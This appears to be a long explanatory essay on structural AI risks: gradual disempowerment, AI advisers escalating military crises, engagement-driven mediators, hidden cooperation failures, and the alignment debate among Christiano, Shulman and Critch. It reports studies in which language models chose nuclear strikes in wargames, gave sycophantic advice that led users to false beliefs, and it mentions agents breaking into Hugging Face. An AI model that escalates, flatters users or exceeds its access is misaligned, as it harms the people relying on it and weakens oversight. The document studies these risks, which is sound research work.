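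Many such processes are useful. Nobody runs the supply of bread to a large city, and if one baker retires, the others sell more. A process can therefore fit Critch's concept without being harmful, but the concept can help us see how to change one that is. If a rule binds every firm at once, no rival can pick up the lost business. The Montreal Protocol did this for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

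### Would the companies run out of customers and owners?

According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and about 60% of output is paid to workers. Companies that replaced all their workers would therefore seem to destroy their own market.

But companies can also be the final buyers of goods. Suppose an economy produces goods worth 100 a year and pays 60 in wages and 40 to owners. If machines replace every worker, the whole 100 goes to owners. They might spend 30 on themselves and 70 on new mines, power stations and data centres. All the goods are still sold, but mostly to companies. Production continues even though people without shares or public support have nothing to spend.

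Owners are a more serious obstacle, since they can take the profits, sell the company or replace the board. Competition weakens this power but doesn't remove it. Suppose two companies start at the same size and earn 20% a year on their capital. One pays half of its profit to its owners, and the other reinvests everything. After 20 years, the second is nearly six times as large as the first and holds 85% of their combined capital. Most of the economy would then belong to the owners who take out the least profit. In practice, returns would probably fall as the companies grew, which would narrow the gap. Kulveit and colleagues add that some AI systems might in effect own themselves.

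Owners also need water and air, however, so they would have strong reason to act if their companies threatened either. The final step of the story can happen only if owners don't understand the danger in time, or if courts and police can no longer enforce the owners' decisions. The objection is therefore strong against a future in which the economy serves no one, but weak against one in which a few owners live well and everyone else depends on their generosity.

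### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, David Krueger and colleagues argue that people's influence over governments and culture could weaken along with their place in the economy. In their view, the economy, governments and culture serve people reasonably well because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because all three depend on people's work. A café chain that needs baristas has to offer wages that baristas will accept, and the baristas can then buy coffee. Even the cruellest governments of the past relied on human workers and soldiers, who therefore kept some influence. Every society so far has depended on people's work, so it is easy to miss how important that dependence is.

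The argument has five steps, each with its own assumption:

1. AI does most work better and more cheaply than people. This assumes that it can also do the new jobs that automation creates. A calculator took over arithmetic, but someone still had to know what to calculate.
2. Institutions replace people. This assumes that those who hold back lose out. Human workers also come with payroll taxes and safety rules that don't apply to AI, and students may stop training for jobs that seem doomed, which makes people still less competitive.
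3. Institutions serve people less well. This assumes that being needed protects people more than law, habit or sympathy does.
4. Decline in one area speeds decline in the others. This assumes that none stays strong enough to correct the rest.
5. People can't regain their influence. This assumes that the loss goes too far before they act together.

As an example of the fourth step, suppose a government raises most of its revenue from a few AI companies instead of from wages. Ministers then risk losing that revenue if they anger the companies, as well as losing an election if they anger voters. The companies press for lower taxes and get them, which leaves the government less money to support people who have lost their wages. Those people buy less, so newspapers and broadcasters depend more on the companies' advertising. A campaign to tax the companies then gets less coverage.

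How far the decline goes depends on the strength of each link, as with the selling loop in the flash crash. Suppose for each point of economic influence people lose, they also lose half a point of political influence, and vice versa. An initial economic loss of 10 points then grows to about 13 and stops. If each point lost leads to a further loss of 0.9 points, the economic loss grows to about 53. If it leads to a further loss of a full point, the decline continues until people have no influence left. These numbers are invented, and the real ones would be very hard to measure.

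Kulveit and colleagues call the milder result *relative disempowerment*. People may be richer than today while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero. In *absolute disempowerment*, people can't afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

The third step is open to doubt, because governments already look after many people whose work they don't need. Pensioners are among the best-protected groups in many democracies, largely because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners have working relatives, and that most workers expect to grow old themselves.

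Oil states offer a partial test of this argument, since a government funded by oil depends less on its citizens' work. Several of them are autocracies, which fits the argument. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive if they are in place first. Qatar is not a democracy, yet it gives its citizens generous benefits, so people with little political influence don't always become poor. But these states still needed human soldiers, officials and engineers, so they never faced the full change that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

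Sienicki and Sienicki challenge the last step. They accept that delegation could gradually reduce people's influence, but point out that delegation alone doesn't make the loss permanent. People may keep the right to decide, have alternatives to the AI, and run institutions that can reverse the delegation. An argument that disempowerment would be permanent has to explain how all of these safeguards would fail.

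*Gradual Disempowerment* argues in partial reply that people might try to protect their economic position through government, but companies that profit from automation would use their growing wealth to influence the same government and public opinion. This explains why reversal could become harder each year, but doesn't establish a point after which it is impossible. Kulveit and colleagues also make the separate, disputed claim that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent disempowerment.

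### Two leaders with fast advice

A military crisis could become catastrophic within hours, whereas the economic and institutional pathways would take decades. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI is therefore more likely to advise leaders than to replace them. But *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) warns that leaders with too much information may follow the advice almost without thinking, which would in practice delegate the decision to AI.

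Suppose countries A and B do not want to fight. Each has an AI adviser that estimates a 1% chance that the other will attack. A moves some aircraft to safer bases. B's adviser reasons that a country planning an attack is twice as likely to do this as a peaceful one, so it roughly doubles its estimate and recommends a similar precaution. A's adviser then makes the same calculation about B. After each side has seen seven such moves, both advisers put the chance of an attack at 56%, and one of them may recommend striking first.

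The advisers mistakenly treat every move as new evidence of hostility. After the first move, each side is responding to the other, and a peaceful country would respond in much the same way as a hostile one. Human staff can make this mistake too, and it resembles the fears that may have driven the mobilisations of 1914. Speed makes the mistake harder to correct, as with the two manufacturers who kept cutting each other's credit. At ten minutes an exchange, the leaders have little more than an hour, whereas President Kennedy's advisers held at least 43 hours of recorded meetings during the Cuban missile crisis.

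This pathway assumes that leaders on both sides follow the advice when time is short, that each fears waiting more than acting, and that no hotline or sceptical general stops the escalation. It also assumes that the advisers favour force, or at least fail to account for their own side's part in the crisis. Simulations with language models mainly test this last assumption.

### Crisis simulations

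Rivera and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment. In each run, eight agents using the same language model each led an invented country for 14 simulated days. They chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and the researchers did not tell them it was a simulation. All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, showed some hard-to-predict escalation, and most escalated even when the simulation began without a conflict. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare.

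*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in a longer contest. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games in pairs, as leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The table shows the share of games in which each model went at least as far as each level listed.

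| Model | Tactical nuclear strike | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. When one model took a nuclear-level action, from a show of force upwards, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

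The models also misread each other in ways that fit the pathway. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in games without a deadline, but it used nuclear weapons in every game that had one. In two of those games, Gemini mentioned GPT-5.2's record of empty threats just before GPT-5.2 attacked. The simulation also imitated accidents by sometimes replacing a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and it showed the change only to the side whose action it had replaced. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars began this way, after it had chosen a lesser but already extreme action, while Gemini started its all-out war deliberately.

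The game's design may have made these figures worse. The side that escalated further gained territory, so a player who showed restraint against an aggressive opponent usually lost. Payne also based the two countries on the early Cold War and described one leader as unpredictable and fond of risk. Still, the rules didn't force either side to use nuclear weapons. When GPT-5.2 played against itself, neither side used them in 40 turns.

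Jensen and colleagues asked simpler questions and got much less aggressive answers. They gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios with real countries as the main actors, and asked each question five times. In the half of the scenarios that dealt with escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8–22% depending on the model.

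GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so its results show how much the setting matters. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. With a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, GPT-5.2 would have used them in about 28% of games of that length, but it used them in 64%. An opponent, a deadline and a reward for escalation seem to account for much of the difference, and a real crisis might include all three.

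The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though some of that gap may reflect real differences in strategy. According to Jensen and colleagues, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English. A leader therefore couldn't reliably predict a rival's advice by asking the same model the same question.

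Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues compared their models with people, so their results can't show that AI advice would be worse than a general's. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) made that comparison in a wargame about a US-China conflict. Models and human players agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models could be more aggressive on the rest, depending on the model and the prompt. Payne describes these models as "significantly more aggressive" than the human players, which makes the result sound clearer than it was.

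Users may also be able to make the advice calmer. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with a small model from the French company Mistral. Making the model's output less random cut its escalation score by 48%. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57% and ended its nuclear strikes. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

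This result is encouraging, but it comes from one small model in a game that didn't measure whether countries achieved their goals. A government might also remove the instruction if it feared a rival would exploit its caution. That would be another social dilemma, in which both sides would be safer with cautious advisers but neither would trust the other to keep theirs.

### Treaties that slowly stop working

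Diplomacy is the usual remedy for such crises, but AI could also weaken diplomacy even when there is no crisis. In Critch and Russell's story of the "corrupt mediator", software settles small disputes between governments while making their agreements ever more complicated. Its maker, a company called Mediation.AI, treats user engagement as a sign of good performance.

Suppose two countries argue over fishing rights. The software ends each quarrel with a new exception, such as extra permits for 20 boats in March. An agreement with 10 clauses has 45 pairs that could conflict, but one with 200 has 19,900. Eventually only the software can work out what the treaty allows. Every new conflict between clauses gives officials another reason to use it, and its engagement score rises as the treaty gets worse. In the story, governments end up with less reason to cooperate, which leads to more wars.

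One country can't solve the problem by giving up the software, because its partners also need it to read the treaties. This scenario assumes that the company never measures whether the agreements last, that governments don't insist on texts their own lawyers can understand, and that nobody connects the wars with the mediator. The first assumption is believable, since people in experiments rated flattering advice more highly even though it made them less willing to repair a quarrel. The second is harder to accept for major treaties, which lawyers and parliaments examine closely, than for the thousands of minor agreements.

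Tests of current models give little reason for either hope or alarm about AI in diplomacy. In Jensen and colleagues' arms-control scenarios, GLM-4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to cooperate about 70% of the time, whereas ERNIE 4.5 and GPT-5.2 cooperated in more than half of their answers. Many of the refusals may be due to the lack of a middle option. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of these questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing conditional cooperation instead. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* warns that two countries could sign a treaty and then rely on their own AI models, with neither able to verify that the other's model would not recommend a catastrophic escalation.

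### What is shown, modelled and imagined

Real cases support only the early steps of these pathways. Competition has led firms to let software make trades and set prices, which has sometimes caused harm that no owner seems to have intended. In tests, current language models sometimes recommend nuclear threats and often change their answers, but developers replace these models quickly, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

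Simulations cover some of the middle steps. Payne's games model a crisis between two AI leaders, but not between two people with AI advisers. In the simulation by Willis and colleagues, users copied whoever earned more, and this often spread selfish agents. That is a small model of the competitive pressure behind the production web. Results like these depend heavily on rules the researchers chose.

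The final steps are imagined. They include an economy that no longer needs people and can't be stopped, a public that can never regain its influence, and treaties so complex that they lead to war. Kulveit and colleagues support their version with arguments about incentives, while the production web and the corrupt mediator are presented as fiction.

Sienicki and Sienicki stress that evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the whole pathway. If a pathway has five steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance of reaching the end is about 33%, or about 3% if each step has a 50% chance. All the pathways begin with people handing over decisions to AI to keep up with rivals, so strong evidence that people can slow this down together would make every pathway less likely.

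## Why might these risks be harder to see?

People can work together to slow a harmful process only if they notice it. Cooperation failures may be hard to notice, even when the harm is large, for at least five reasons. The example of an imaginary river valley helps explain them.

Twenty farms lie along a river that floods every few years. A flood bank would protect all of them, but only if it has no gaps, so nobody will start building until all 20 owners have signed a contract. Each owner asks an AI adviser whether to sign. The advisers correctly point out that the bank would take up a strip of good land and suggest waiting for a better survey. Most owners sign anyway, but one decides to wait, and the plan lapses. When the river next floods, the owners blame the rain and don't connect the damage to the advice.

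### No culprit and no breach

These risks can be harder to see because they may not produce an incident that anyone can report. A fraud victim can go to the police, and a break-in leaves traces. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR had an intrusion to investigate. In the valley, nobody has anything to report, because the advice was accurate, the owner who waited was within her rights, and the rain would have come anyway.

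Tshilidzi Marwala's opinion piece *The Invisible Handshake* (United Nations University, 2026) describes another harm that can arise even when each model works as intended and nobody behaves irresponsibly. Someone pastes one chatbot's summary into a second chatbot to check it. The second chatbot builds on the summary instead of checking it, so the user thinks that two independent sources agree. Marwala argues that some uncertainty is lost with every transfer until an assumption looks like a fact. The piece has no data, so it can't show how often this happens, but models from different companies often make the same mistakes, which makes false agreement more likely.

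Even if no one is to blame for a harm, someone might still notice it if it were their job to look. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) warn in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* of an "accountability sink", where many parties share a responsibility and nobody ends up holding it. The 20 owners, the companies behind their advisers and the local council could each believe that somebody else was responsible for the flood bank.

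### Conversations that pass their own test

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful patterns in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers measured *disempowerment potential*, a conversation's potential to lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really theirs, or act against their values.

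To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger version rated the rest on a scale from "none" to "severe". In a separate check, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

| Type of harm | Severe potential | Signs that the harm occurred |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
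| Value judgements that aren't the user's own | 0.01–0.1% | None detected |
| Actions that conflict with the user's values | 0.01–0.1% | 0.018% |

These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for false beliefs. The figures in the last column are probably too low, because a user who regrets following some advice may never return to say so. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one type of harm, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

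Some of the patterns could plausibly damage cooperation. In the conversations with potential for false beliefs, the most common subject was what another person was thinking. In others, Claude called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic", or wrote messages that users apparently sent word for word. Some users later regretted these messages and wrote things like "it wasn't me". The partner had no chance to give their side, like Julia in the story of the cynical email helper.

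But Sharma and colleagues measured harm to the individual user, so their method would miss the flood bank problem. An adviser that gives accurate information and leaves the decision to the user gets the lowest harm rating on their scales, so all 20 conversations in the valley would probably get that rating. The fictional trial of the indulging advice bot had the same weakness.

### Advice that people like

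Companies often learn about a bad product from complaints. Sharma and colleagues therefore also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average, for all three types of harm.

When a conversation showed that users had acted against their own values, they rated it well below average, often because they had already expressed regret. But they gave above-average ratings when they had come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't realise it was false. This fits the experiments in which people preferred sycophantic advice.

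The ratings don't prove that users liked the harmful part. They apply to whole conversations, come only from people who chose to give them, and don't show how the same users would have rated a different reply. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues couldn't determine why. One possible reason is that as models improve, fewer users leave ratings to complain about simple mistakes, so troubling conversations make up a larger share of those rated.

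If users reward such advice, training could make it more common. Developers often train chatbots with a *preference model*, a program that predicts which replies people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues had Claude write 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, then used a preference model to select the best ones. Selecting from more replies barely changed the share of disempowering answers. The prompts were artificial, but the result suggests that this kind of training wouldn't reliably remove the problem, though it might not worsen it much either.

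The owners in the valley would probably be satisfied too. Each adviser pointed out a real drawback of the contract, and an owner who avoided losing land has no reason to give the advice a thumbs down.

### Agreements that never happen

Suppose each of the 20 owners has a 95% chance of being willing to sign, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 sign is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If AI advice lowers each owner's chance to 93%, the chance that all 20 sign falls to about 23%. A change of two percentage points per owner cuts the chance of a flood bank by about a third. The size of this effect depends strongly on how many people have to agree.

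| Parties | Success if each is 95% willing | Success if each is 93% willing | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 86% | 4% |
| 5 | 77% | 70% | 10% |
| 20 | 36% | 23% | 35% |
| 50 | 7.7% | 2.7% | 65% |

A researcher could look for the change by comparing owners who had AI advice with owners who didn't. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of owners needed in each group is then roughly

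(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.93 × 0.07) / 0.02² ≈ 2,200.

The first bracket reflects the two error rates, the second reflects how much owners' decisions vary, and 0.02 is the difference to detect. Detecting a drop of one percentage point, from 95% to 94%, would require nearly four times as many owners.

Counting flood banks would be difficult too, even though the gap between 36% and 23% is wider. The researcher would need about 210 valleys in each group, containing 4,200 owners per group, and few countries have 420 similar valleys. The researcher would also need to know about every valley where the plan failed. A land registry may record a signed contract, but it has no entry for an owner who told her neighbours that she would rather wait. If the registry recorded fewer contracts than before, the researcher still couldn't tell whether more plans had failed or fewer people had tried.

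The example assumes that the owners decide independently and that nobody tries to change a refusal. If all 20 followed the same adviser, they might all sign or all refuse, and in that extreme case the chance of a flood bank would fall only from 95% to 93%. Correlated decisions would help here, although they were dangerous for the hospitals. Neighbours can also offer a reluctant owner money or try to persuade her. If half of those who refused then agreed, AI advice would reduce the chance of success by about a fifth instead of a third.

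Benefits can stay hidden for the same reason. If AI advice raised each owner's willingness from 0.95 to 0.97, the chance of a flood bank would rise from 36% to 54%. Owners who got one could not tell that a different adviser might have left them without it.

### Data in separate places

No AI company has all the information it would need, even though 2,200 observations isn't many for companies with millions of users. Suppose the 20 owners are divided equally among four AI companies. Each company has five conversations about a flood bank, and the average number of willing owners among the five falls from 4.75 to 4.65. The company doesn't know who signed in the end. The lawyer who handles the contract knows that, but not what advice each owner received.

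Sharma and colleagues faced similar limits inside a single company. They studied only Claude and looked at each conversation separately instead of following users over time. They also had to use the rated conversations to study changes over a year, because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for a limited period. Such limits are reasonable, since most people wouldn't want companies to pool their private conversations.

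Delegates make the problem harder, because a deal between two companies' agents may leave each company with only part of the record. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish three settings according to who governs the agents:

- One organisation governs all the agents and can change any of them.
- Several organisations put agents into a shared environment, such as a marketplace, and agree on its rules.
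- Agents meet on the open internet, where no central authority governs them.

Reid and colleagues warn that agents from different organisations can produce failures that no single organisation's controls can address, and that failures in the open setting appear across whole populations. A company that checks only its own agents could therefore find nothing wrong. Their report doesn't directly analyse dealings between consumers' agents, such as those of the trumpeter and her neighbour.

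### Do institutions look for them?

In 2025, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). One approach is an "if-then" commitment, under which a developer must add safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a set threshold for a dangerous capability. Several companies took a similar step that year, releasing new models with extra safeguards because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

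Capability thresholds work well for dangers that a developer can find by testing one model. The flood bank's failure didn't depend on any dangerous capability, and a much weaker model could have given the same advice. Testing before release also can't show how many neighbours will later ask the same question.

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan (Shah et al.) leaves out structural risks, so its proposed monitoring is meant to catch people who seek dangerous capabilities and to limit harm from misaligned models. That monitoring would not flag an AI adviser that faithfully serves a law-abiding farmer. The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to addressing structural risks because it covers collusion and miscoordination, but only as model tendencies that might lead to a risk.

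Researchers who catalogue AI risks have paid the subject little attention too. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks and sorted most of them into 24 types. One type was "multi-agent risks", such as conflict, collusion and a lack of shared information and trust. Only 7% of the frameworks, or about five, mentioned this type, whereas more than 75% covered the wider group it belongs to, safety failures and limitations. *The AI risk repository* suggests that future frameworks may need to give multi-agent risks more attention.

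The 7% probably understates how much researchers think about these problems. Slattery and colleagues left out documents devoted to a single kind of risk, which would exclude a specialised report like Hammond and colleagues'. Their main search dates from April 2024, when AI agents were less common. Cooperation failures can also appear under other headings. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the repository's public guide, puts the delegation of key decisions under "loss of human agency and autonomy", and races between AI developers under "competitive dynamics".

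Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts about the same 24 types of risk in a *Delphi study*, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated the severity of only the risks they knew about, and 109 claimed expertise in multi-agent risks. The five types rated most severe on average were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information.

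Multi-agent risks were not in the top five, but the experts gave each of the 24 types at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion, even assuming practical, cost-effective safeguards. Competitive dynamics is also a structural risk, although it concerns the race between developers rather than the combined choices of their users. One expert called multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks than particular risk on their own". If many experts think this way, they may have counted some of the harm from cooperation failures under other types.

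The study's method may favour visible harms because, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, experts may find it easier to picture a security disaster at each level of severity than a gradual social change. Overreliance on AI ranked 8th when the experts named their three greatest concerns, but only 20th by severity. Many participants also volunteered because they work on AI risk, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The study is therefore better evidence of what experts pay attention to than of how likely each catastrophe is.

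Bengio and colleagues describe the general problem as an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. They write that systematic data on how common and severe harms are is limited even for scams and blackmail, which have victims who can be counted. Evidence is probably scarcer still for harms without an obvious victim. Their report also concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, and its two chapters on systemic risks are about jobs and human autonomy. But as Reid and colleagues note, Bengio and colleagues do recognise that interactions between agents add risks of their own.

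### Is there anything to see?

People may see few cooperation failures simply because few occur. Severe problems were rare in the conversations with Claude, and few of the adults in Pew's survey said chatbots affected their relationships. Cooperative advice helped groups in the flood game, and the chip traders did best with delegates. The five reasons explain how a harm could stay hidden, but they aren't evidence that one exists.

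How much we can learn from a lack of reports depends on how likely we would be to hear about a problem. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI already causes some kind of cooperation failure on a large scale. If there were a 90% chance that such failures would have come to light by now, hearing nothing should lower the estimate to about 9%. If that chance were only 20%, the estimate should fall only to about 44%.

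Some failures are easy to see. Traders noticed the flash crash within minutes, because share prices are public and the fall was sudden. The restaurant owners would see their empty tables on the first Friday, and a court would know that its queue had grown to 20 years. If AI agents had already caused many failures like these, people would probably have heard about them. The lack of reports is much weaker evidence against slow changes in private life, such as more distrust between friends or fewer agreements between neighbours.

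A small effect can be easy to find if someone keeps the right records. Researchers could detect the two-cent rise in German petrol margins because every station had to report its prices. By contrast, economists still have to estimate RealPage's effect on rents with models that produce very different results.

Better records could help to show whether slow, private failures are hidden or rare.

| What to observe | If failures are common but hidden | If failures are rare |
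|---|---|---|
| Agreements of different sizes, including those that fail | Success falls slightly for two parties and sharply for 20 as AI advice spreads | Success stays the same or rises at every size |
| Whole groups that receive AI advice at random | They reach fewer agreements, even if their members like the advice | They reach as many agreements or more |
| Both people in a quarrel after one has asked an AI | The other person reports more lasting damage than in quarrels without AI | The other person reports no more damage than usual |
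| Anonymous totals of advice from several companies | Many people get the same advice where acting on it together does harm | Advice varies, or acting on it together is harmless |

None of these observations alone would show that AI is the cause. Agreements between many parties would also become rarer if people trusted one another less for reasons unrelated to AI. Random assignment would better separate AI's effects from other causes, provided that researchers assign whole apartment buildings or villages instead of individuals. Assigning individuals would repeat the mistake of testing the advice bot on people whose friends didn't use it.

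Google's routing experiment in ten US cities shows that such a test can work. It detected a 0.35% gain in speed, which saves about six seconds on a 30-minute trip, too little for any driver to notice.

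## Would well-aligned AI be enough, and what else could help?

AI systems might spot cooperation failures that people miss. For example, a program that follows traffic across a whole city can detect a six-second delay that no driver would notice. A system aligned with its own principal could warn that principal about such failures and help arrange something better. Some researchers therefore expect alignment to prevent most of them, but others think that systems aligned in this way could still cause them.

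### The case for alignment

The debate took shape in 2021, in replies to the essay in which Critch described the production web. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, asked how the companies' owners could lose everything if their AI systems were working for them. He argued that an aligned AI chief executive would explain to the board where things were heading, and that if drinking water ran short, it would put as much effort into securing water as into building factories. He considered a system misaligned if it kept the board content from day to day while drifting from what the board wanted, so he read the story as an ordinary failure of alignment.

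Christiano also doubted that competition would push human interests aside quickly. Suppose one group reinvests 95% of its income and spends the rest on people, while everyone else reinvests 99%. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, the group's share has fallen by about a third. (He put the loss at half, but compound growth gives the smaller figure.) A company that paid out half of its profit would fall behind much faster, but keeping people safe and comfortable might cost far less than that.

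Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, applied similar reasoning to governments. He estimated that the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produce about 40% of the world's output and have an even larger share of the AI industry. They regulate companies over much smaller dangers than extinction, and have so far avoided nuclear war with one another. If their AI advisers honestly warned them of a catastrophe, they would have the motive and the power to stop it. Shulman accepted that the United States and China might still knowingly take enormous risks, and that his argument would weaken if small firms or countries could match the large ones in AI.

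Most cooperation failures are less dramatic, and AI could prevent some of them by making agreements cheaper to negotiate. The economist Ronald Coase argued that people can settle externalities themselves if bargaining costs them little, as the trumpeter and her neighbour did. The Cosmos Institute essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, by Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, suggests that AI agents could help people escape zero-sum traps this way. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) proposes agents that negotiate for writers and artists. It reports about 280 licensing deals between copyright owners and AI companies by April 2026, including one with News Corp reportedly worth over $250 million. A photographer who wants a few cents per picture can't afford a lawyer to negotiate, but an agent could do it for almost nothing.

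Rivals might also benefit from advice that they all trust. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber imagines governments tempted to sabotage one another's AI systems before anyone gains a decisive lead. If their AI advisers reason well and can trust one another's reasoning, every government learns the likely consequences and knows that the others have too. Similarly, an ordinary person who privately worries about a technology may speak up after realising that most other people's advisers have told them the same thing.

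Goldhaber gives several reasons for doubt. Advisers might flatter each user's existing beliefs or favour the companies that built them, and it may be hard to check whether their advice is wise. Trustworthy advisers may also take longer to build than merely capable ones. When Jensen and colleagues asked current models about the same nuclear crisis five times, the models often gave different answers, so two governments that trust the same adviser could still receive conflicting advice.

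### Finding words that a group can accept

The best-known experimental evidence that AI can help people agree comes from the *Habermas Machine*, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024).

Each member of a small group first wrote down their opinion on a political issue, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model then drafted several statements that might express the group's shared view. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the machine used these rankings to hold a simulated election. The members criticised the winning draft, and the machine repeated the procedure to produce a revised statement.

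The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the discussion. Results were similar in an online citizens' assembly that reflected the UK population.

A preference of 56% is modest, and the human mediators were participants rather than professionals. The groups also only had to agree on a text. Twenty farm owners might endorse a statement about the value of flood protection but still not sign a contract that requires each of them to give up a strip of land.

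### A common signal

An adviser can sometimes help people who still want different things. In 1974, the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced the *correlated equilibrium*, in which players receive recommendations from a common source and nobody gains by disobeying if the others obey. A traffic light is an example. Suppose drivers A and B reach a crossing at the same moment.

| | B waits | B goes |
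|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
| **A goes** | 3, 1 | −8, −8 |

Each driver wants to go first, but a crash is the worst outcome for both. Without a signal or a rule about who has priority, they may choose at random. Going and waiting are equally good for each driver if the other goes 25% of the time. If both drivers go that often, they both wait in 56% of cases and crash in 6%, and each gets an average payoff of 0.25.

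Now suppose a traffic light shows green to one driver and red to the other, chosen by coin toss. The driver with green knows the other will wait, so going earns 3 instead of 0. The driver with red knows the other will go, so waiting earns 1 instead of −8. Both obey out of self-interest, and each averages 2.

AI advisers could provide such signals where there are no traffic lights. For example, two delivery robots that meet in a narrow corridor could use the same random number to decide which one backs up. Their owners needn't trust each other or share any goals, as long as neither owner can tamper with the number.

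### When everyone knows and nothing changes

Such a signal works only if people gain by following it. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the signal recommends, so no signal can make two selfish players cooperate in a single game. A coin toss that sends half the drivers to the slower highway also fails, because those drivers would do better by ignoring it.

Free bargaining doesn't always help either. The 1,000 drivers could agree to take turns on the side road, but anyone who stayed out of the agreement could use it every day. In the river valley, a loyal adviser might tell an owner that nobody can build the flood bank without her signature, so she could ask to be paid for it. Suppose the bank is worth $100,000 more than it costs. If each of the 20 owners demands $10,000, their demands total $200,000, and the plan fails even though they all know what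 they stand to lose.

A warning can even make matters worse. If an adviser correctly predicts that a fishery is about to collapse, a boat owner may tell an AI delegate to catch as much as possible before others do. A delegate that obeys is aligned in Christiano's sense, at least if the owner has thought the order through.

In his reply to Christiano, Critch described the same trap in company boardrooms. At first, the AI chief executive checks its decisions with the board. This slows the company down, so the board tells the AI to check less often, even if the AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would like the others to stop doing this, but they never reach a deal. Critch guessed there was at least a 10% chance this century that competing societies would gradually give up control of AI until humanity died out. He put the chance of a single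 system taking over the world at no more than about 3%.

He also objected to treating alignment as all or nothing. A system that makes the right decision 99.99% of the time still makes about 100 wrong decisions per million.

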